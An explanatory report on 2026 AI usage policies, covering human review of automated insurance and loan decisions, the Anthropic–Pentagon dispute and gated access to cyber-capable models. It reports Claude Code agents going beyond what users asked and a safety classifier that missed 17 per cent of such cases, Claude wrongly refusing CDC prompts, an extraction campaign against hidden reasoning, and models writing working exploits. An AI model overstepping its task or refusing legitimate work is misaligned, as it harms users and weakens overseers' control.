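Suppose a health insurer uses a model to recommend the outcome of 10,000 claims a day, and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing every claim would take about 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight hours each without a break. If each person reviews for only six hours, the insurer needs 139. At an assumed cost of $40 an hour, review adds $3.33 to each claim.

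Anthropic's waiver for wholly favourable outcomes greatly reduces this workload. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that insurers selling through the US government's HealthCare.gov site denied 19 per cent of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. At that rate, our insurer could pay 8,100 claims automatically and send 1,900 denials to reviewers, who would need about 158 hours in total, or 20 working days. Partial payments would add to this time because they are not wholly favourable and would also need review.

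Twenty salaries are still a strong reason to look for a cheaper option, such as sampling. Five people could review a random 5 per cent of claims, or 500 a day. If the model gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, it makes 200 errors a day, and the reviewers would see about 10 of them. That is enough to reveal a recurring fault within a few days, but it doesn't help the other 190 claimants. Sampling alone would breach Anthropic's rule, which applies to each recommendation. Google's "supervision" and Microsoft's "appropriate human oversight" might well permit it.

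The insurer could also keep the reviewers and give them less time. At 30 seconds a claim, 11 people can handle all 10,000. Reviews have been much faster than this even without a language model. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months, after software had flagged the claims, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that pace, one person could clear our insurer's 10,000 claims in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the records would show that a doctor had signed off on every one. Anthropic's requirement that review be meaningful seems aimed at such practices, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't define "meaningful".

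The insurer could instead buy a narrower product. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that don't include the final recommendation, so Claude could condense a 40-page file into one page and leave the outcome to a claims handler. The handler would then have to think about the claim, which is much of the rule's purpose, but the insurer would save only reading time. The exemption is also weak because a summary that omits the one letter supporting the claimant can decide the outcome as surely as a recommendation to deny, and nobody has to check the summary against the file.

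For a start-up selling to insurers, these choices largely determine what its product is worth. If insurers must hire 20 people to use the product, the start-up can no longer sell it as a replacement for the claims department. A competitor that interprets "human review" more loosely can charge less, and the buyer may not be able to tell which company has interpreted the term correctly.

### What a developer can see

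A claims handler, like the loan officer, reviews the model's recommendation on the customer's own computers, where Anthropic cannot see the review. Under zero data retention, Anthropic may not even have a record of the recommendation.

The traffic could still contain some evidence of a breach. A customer's standing instructions to the model may describe a process with no person in it. Agent traffic provides more evidence, because the model itself may operate the tool that issues the denial. If it calls that tool two seconds after reaching its conclusion, nobody has reviewed the case, unless the tool only queues the denial for someone to approve. The developer would have to ask the customer which of these the tool does.

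Records from the customer would be much better evidence. A developer could ask how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they overrule the model and what qualifies them to do so. It could also ask the customer to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. None of the five developers' policies requires customers to keep such records. In *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, Anthropic describes committed partners as "a second line of defense", though with human review they are closer to the only one.

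Complaints from the public could fill part of the gap, but Anthropic's disclosure rule makes it harder for people to complain to the right developer. A lender that uses Claude must tell a rejected applicant that AI was involved, but does not have to name Anthropic or Claude. An applicant who suspects that no person reviewed the case can complain to the lender, but cannot tell which developer's policy the lender may have broken.

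All the developers reserve the right to penalise customers. Anthropic may warn them or slow, limit or end their access. Microsoft may withdraw a service at its sole discretion. According to its help page on enforcing the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts after repeated ones. The page's examples of the misuse Google looks for include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get round safety filters, but not automated decisions without supervision.

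No developer appears to have publicly reported suspending a customer for not having a human reviewer. The enforcement that companies do report concerns behaviour they can see on their own servers. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI detected a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, in which more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests over two days. OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts and had stopped the activity by 28 July. Those requests followed a recognisable pattern, but skipped human review can't be detected this way because an insurer sends the same requests whether or not it carries out the review.

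In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk raises the same doubt about Anthropic's new policy as a whole. It calls self-regulation by contract a positive step, but asks how Anthropic's safety teams will enforce the terms and whether contractual remedies are enough.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even honest compliance helps only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

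When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at all experience levels chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent. The study was small, and most hospitals would not accept an AI system that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40. But the radiologists were trained specialists looking at the original image, an advantage many reviewers of AI output will lack. Experience helped considerably, which supports Anthropic's insistence on a qualified reviewer, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the planted errors.

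Algorithmic advice can also change people's priorities. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government home improvement loans. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk estimate. In the loan experiment, seeing the estimate made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial experiment, it made them react more strongly to perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. A reviewer could therefore correct some of an algorithm's errors and still make harsher decisions than they would have made alone. The participants were not loan officers or judges, whose training and habits might protect them from this effect.

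The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. Reviewers who cannot tell good advice from bad will sometimes overrule the model when it is right.

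This finding complicates the case for review rules in usage policies, because reviewers help most where the model is weak, and customers are least likely to automate those tasks. As models improve, reviewers may become more likely to make results worse. However, the experiments mostly used older and narrower systems than today's language models, and they measured average performance. A review rule might still be worth having if it slightly lowered average accuracy but prevented a few disastrous decisions.

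Reviewers did better in a real case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike a reviewer with 30 seconds and a summary, the staff could check the score against other information about the family.

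### Approval requests from coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents approve AI actions far more often than almost anyone else. Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and warned that people who approve so many stop paying close attention.

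The figure does not measure how careful users were, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. A reviewer who approves 93 harmless requests and stops 7 dangerous ones has done a perfect job. Judging how careful users were would require knowing how many of the approved requests were dangerous.

Anthropic responded by replacing many of the requests with a classifier that allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the 52 a tired user would have approved. If users did as badly as the radiologists, the classifier is much safer. However, it may share some of the agent's blind spots, because it is also a model made by Anthropic.

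Experienced users had already begun to monitor Claude and step in when they saw it going wrong, instead of approving each step. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

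Anthropic concluded that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Nine months later, its usage policy required approval of every high-risk recommendation. The two positions are compatible if the kinds of work they cover differ enough. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and restore yesterday's version, and has good reason to. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim may never find out, and the harm falls on the claimant. Supervision without approval of each action suits work where mistakes show up quickly and affect the supervisor, which is true of few of Anthropic's 11 high-risk areas. The difficulty of detecting mistakes later is a reason to require approval in those areas, but a reviewer with five minutes may not catch them either.

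### Responsibility without detection

Ben Green rejects most rules of this kind based on the evidence on oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches: restricting decisions made solely by a machine, emphasizing that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and requiring "meaningful" human input. OpenAI's rule resembles the first approach and Anthropic's the last, though Green was writing about governments.

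Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the job that human review policies give them, since they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality or spot its errors. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the staff who were supposed to catch its mistakes. He would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would also have a say before the system went live.

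A developer could apply the same idea by asking customers to show, before launch, that their reviewers catch planted errors. This would be similar to OpenAI's former production review for GPT-3, but limited to high-risk products. It would also bring back the delays that OpenAI was glad to end, and a developer that tried it alone could lose customers to competitors.

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. The person affected can question a named reviewer, and a court can examine that reviewer's conduct. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. A reviewer who expects to explain a refusal may take more care over it, and an organisation that must employ reviewers has to keep some staff who understand the work.

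The strength of this reply depends on whether the person held responsible has the power to act. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A claims reviewer with a quota of 100 files a day fits the description. Anthropic reduces the risk by requiring that reviewers have the authority to change the output, but it leaves their workload to the employer.

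Review clauses also move responsibility away from developers. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", according to ConductAtlas, and Bloomberg Government describes such terms as part of OpenAI's effort to insulate itself from liability for legal advice. If the model gives bad advice and the customer's reviewer passes it on, the developer can cite the contract in its defense. This is partly reasonable, because the customer knows the applicant and the local law and the developer does not. But it gives the developer less reason to find out whether the review works.

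Appeals are the cheapest way to give people a human decision, and they let claimants add information that the file may lack. KFF's figures suggest that they can correct many mistakes: insurers reversed their original decision in 44 per cent of the appeals they heard in 2023. But patients appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of denials. At that rate, the insurer with 1,900 denials a day would receive fewer than 19 appeals a day, which three people could handle with an hour for each appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other denials. Still, it suggests that an insurer relying on appeals alone would leave many wrong denials in place, mostly for people who were too ill, too busy or too unsure of their rights to object.

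## Early 2026: the dispute over human control in military use

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to two of Anthropic's limits. It had far more power over the company than a lender or insurer, which can do little about review rules it dislikes except buy from someone else. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Anthropic sued, and by late 2026 it had won in one federal court and lost in another.

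### The contract and the ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

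Anthropic gave the department a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were in force when the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

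Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

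### What a person had to decide

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital. Under this definition, Claude could help find a target if a person still had some part in choosing or attacking it, but it is unclear how large that part had to be. An officer's two-second approval of each strike might have been enough to keep a weapon outside the definition, a weakness the ban shared with civilian review clauses.

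Amodei objected to these weapons mainly because the systems were not yet reliable enough. He accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept the offer. Better test results could therefore have removed much of his objection, but not all of it, because he also wanted oversight and guardrails to replace the judgement that trained troops exercise.

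Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mostly on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. His example was the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also gave the department a practical reason, that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But a more reliable model would make the surveillance more effective, and adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable to Amodei, so only the other refusal, about weapons, concerned human control.

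The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The department still would not accept a contract that ruled out these uses.

### A contract, the law or a technical control

If an agency bought location records and asked a model to profile everyone who attended a protest, Anthropic's contract could forbid the profiling even if it were legal. But Anthropic would have to rely on the agency to comply, because it could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to those either. It could object only if it learned of the breach some other way.

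An "any lawful use" clause would forbid the profiles only if they were already illegal, and the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether they were. Parnell's assurance was about illegal surveillance, so it did not address Amodei's worry about legal surveillance. The advantage of relying on the law is that it applies whichever company supplies the model, and Congress can change it.

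A technical control, such as refusal training or a classifier, could block the request without relying on the agency's good faith, but it could also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Technical controls are also less suited to enforcing the ban on autonomous weapons because, as with insurance claims, the request may look the same whether or not a person checks the answer.

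Under Hegseth's January order, any new AI contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI also had to permit any lawful use. He told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, though he was trying to win a negotiation at the time.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department on 27 February, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which suggests a technical control alongside the contract. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views. An angry memo from a competitor is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. Their value depends on what they block and whether the department can have them changed or switched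 off.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What happened to agencies and contractors

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

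The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It barred the company from supplying products for national security systems, whether as a contractor or subcontractor. Amodei argued that contractors could keep using Claude for anything unrelated to their work for the department. A contractor could not easily tell from the two texts whether it had to stop using Claude on one project or throughout the company. The next day the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts.

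Civilian agencies moved faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

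The dispute also affected companies that had built on Claude. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had partnerships frozen, and that they might need to re-engineer products. The members also had no clear guidance on how to handle existing products that Claude had helped create. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

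The armed forces could not stop using Claude so quickly. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate is hard to check because a court suspended many of the measures within a month. Investors were not put off for long. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

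### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive the formal determination in the Washington case until 19 March.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
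| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the measures | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by 2 votes to 1 |

The California case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her March injunction, Lin (2026) objected to the punishment but left the department free to move to another supplier. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported.

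In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department's case relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

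Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after deployment, and the department did not dispute this. The department argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. This did not persuade Lin, because the department tests each new Claude model before using it and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

In Washington, the appeals court gave more weight to the government's judgement on national security. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that the department could therefore reasonably fear the company would design the model to refuse work the contract allowed, according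 to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that a supply chain risk does not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

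The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings can partly be reconciled because they concern different kinds of control. Anthropic's inability to enforce its usage policy on the department's systems helped it in California, but its decisions before delivery about what to train a model to refuse hurt it in Washington. Other developers also train their models to refuse requests, so Katsas's reasoning could apply to them if they came into conflict with the department. Anthropic similarly asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

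On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably grant one, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for department work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, so a contractor with both military and civilian clients can keep it for civilian work but needs another model for defence work.

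### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael gave the court an example, saying that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is right, a commander in an emergency might have had to wait for Anthropic's response.

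Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the department's operational expertise. This is a good argument for the ban on autonomous weapons. An aircraft maker may refuse to certify a plane for conditions in which it might crash, and the air force would not usually call that a veto.

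The argument supports the surveillance ban less well, because understanding how Claude fails gives Anthropic little insight into how much privacy Americans should have. For that ban, the company has to rely on the simpler claim that a business may decline work it considers wrong if the customer can go elsewhere. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said it had plenty to choose from. The claim would be harder to defend if only one company could supply something the military urgently needed.

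Small Wars Journal published a different criticism, that Anthropic's ethics are selective because the company warns of mass unemployment from AI while selling the technology as fast as it can. That may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether Claude can safely choose targets.

Other suppliers also limit what a refusal can achieve. Anthropic could decline to supply Claude for mass surveillance, but the department could ask a developer that had accepted "any lawful use" to do the same work. Congress would have to make mass surveillance illegal to stop it.

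## February to May 2026: restricted access to cyber capabilities

While Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over two limits on Claude, it and OpenAI were deciding who could use their strongest models to find security flaws in software. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its makers did not intend. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a vulnerability, but a defender then writes a patch to fix it, while an attacker writes an exploit, working code that takes advantage of it.

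OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that earlier restrictions on cybersecurity requests had hindered legitimate work. AI companies had met the same problem in biology in 2025, but a crude filter does much more commercial damage in cybersecurity, because few of their customers handle pathogens, while a great many write software and look for flaws in it as an ordinary part of their work.

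Security skills are also hard to leave out of a good coding model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Claude Mythos Preview's security skills directly to the model's general ability to understand and change complex software.

Restricting access can still give defenders time. A patch protects only the people who have installed it, and anyone who finds the flaw can use it against the rest. If defenders get a stronger model some months before attackers do, they can fix many of the flaws that attackers would have found.

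### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

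The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that claims like these are also good advertising. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) looked up the OpenBSD fix and found a real correction, dated 25 March, to code about 27 years old. He also quoted Anthropic's figures on exploits, which showed a larger change from earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

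The best outside evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It reported two kinds of test. The first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time, and no model had completed any of these before April 2025.

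These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many in sequence. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The Last Ones imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps. Mythos Preview could not finish it, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part and so never really faced the industrial equipment.

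Both ranges were easier than most real targets. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale in late April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

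The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks the length of security task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the estimated doubling time for this length had fallen from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both beaten even the faster trend. How far they beat it is unclear because the test had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

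### OpenAI verifies the user

OpenAI introduced a restricted-access scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It launched the pilot on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. OpenAI put the model on general sale, but trained it to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that these safeguards might also affect honest developers and security professionals while it was adjusting the system.

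Users affected by the restrictions could apply for trusted access. Individuals verified their identity online. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026), this meant submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the identity company Persona processed. Businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users got fewer refusals but still had to follow the usage policy, which prohibited stealing data, spreading malware and testing systems without permission. Researchers who needed a more permissive model had to express interest in a separate, invitation-only scheme.

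On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It could also help with binary reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does and where it is weak without seeing its source code. OpenAI offered the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

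OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also warned that access to the permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, because OpenAI cannot review suspicious requests without records. OpenAI expected the problem to be worse for customers who reached its models through another company's platform, where it might not know who the user was, what system they were working on or why. A bank whose privacy rules require zero data retention could therefore be denied the model even after passing every identity check.

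OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, which gave it three levels of access.

| Level of access | Who could get it | Intended security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | Ordinary programming, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified individuals and teams | Reviewing code, ranking flaws by urgency, analysing malware, checking that a patch works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Simulated attacks, penetration testing and controlled trials of exploits, all with the system owner's permission |

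According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. It was not meant to be much more capable, and OpenAI did not expect it to score higher on every test. OpenAI was therefore selling much the same capability to all customers and limiting how much of it each could use, so the scheme is only as strong as the refusals and classifiers on GPT-5.5.

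OpenAI required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June, to protect approved accounts from theft. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff used phishing-resistant logins.

The programme was only partly open to a small penetration-testing firm. Its testers could have verified themselves and used GPT-5.5 to review a client's code, but OpenAI listed penetration testing itself among the uses for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Neowin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this model would go first to "critical cyber defenders".

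### Anthropic chooses the user

Anthropic withheld the whole model from general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

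Partners could use the model for defensive security, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests. It asked them to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (those it writes). These prices were five times those of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model that other customers could buy. AISI had allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges. An attempt that used them all would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at these rates, before any discounts.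 Many small firms would therefore have used the model sparingly even if access had been unrestricted.

Participants could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Most companies could not apply for access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) stated that access was limited to an initial list of organisations, and that Amazon's account managers would contact those on it. Maintainers of open-source software, however, could apply through a separate Anthropic programme. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations.

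On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the clearest account of how it chose them, states that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. But Anthropic named neither the organisations nor the countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, so excluded companies could not compare themselves with those selected.

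### Ten thousand flaws

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) includes some supporting results from individual companies. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But the partners counted the vulnerabilities themselves, nobody outside the project has checked the total, and companies do not all grade severity alike. Anthropic said it could not publish details before patches were widely installed. This is normal practice in security, but it makes the claim impossible to verify for a while.

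Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners had fixed, and only partial figures are available. Mozilla tested the model on its Firefox browser and fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it found for one release, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

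Much better figures exist for a separate project, in which Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| High or critical flaws in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
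| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, which is impressive, but the model had overstated the severity of many. If the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 that are truly high or critical. (The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

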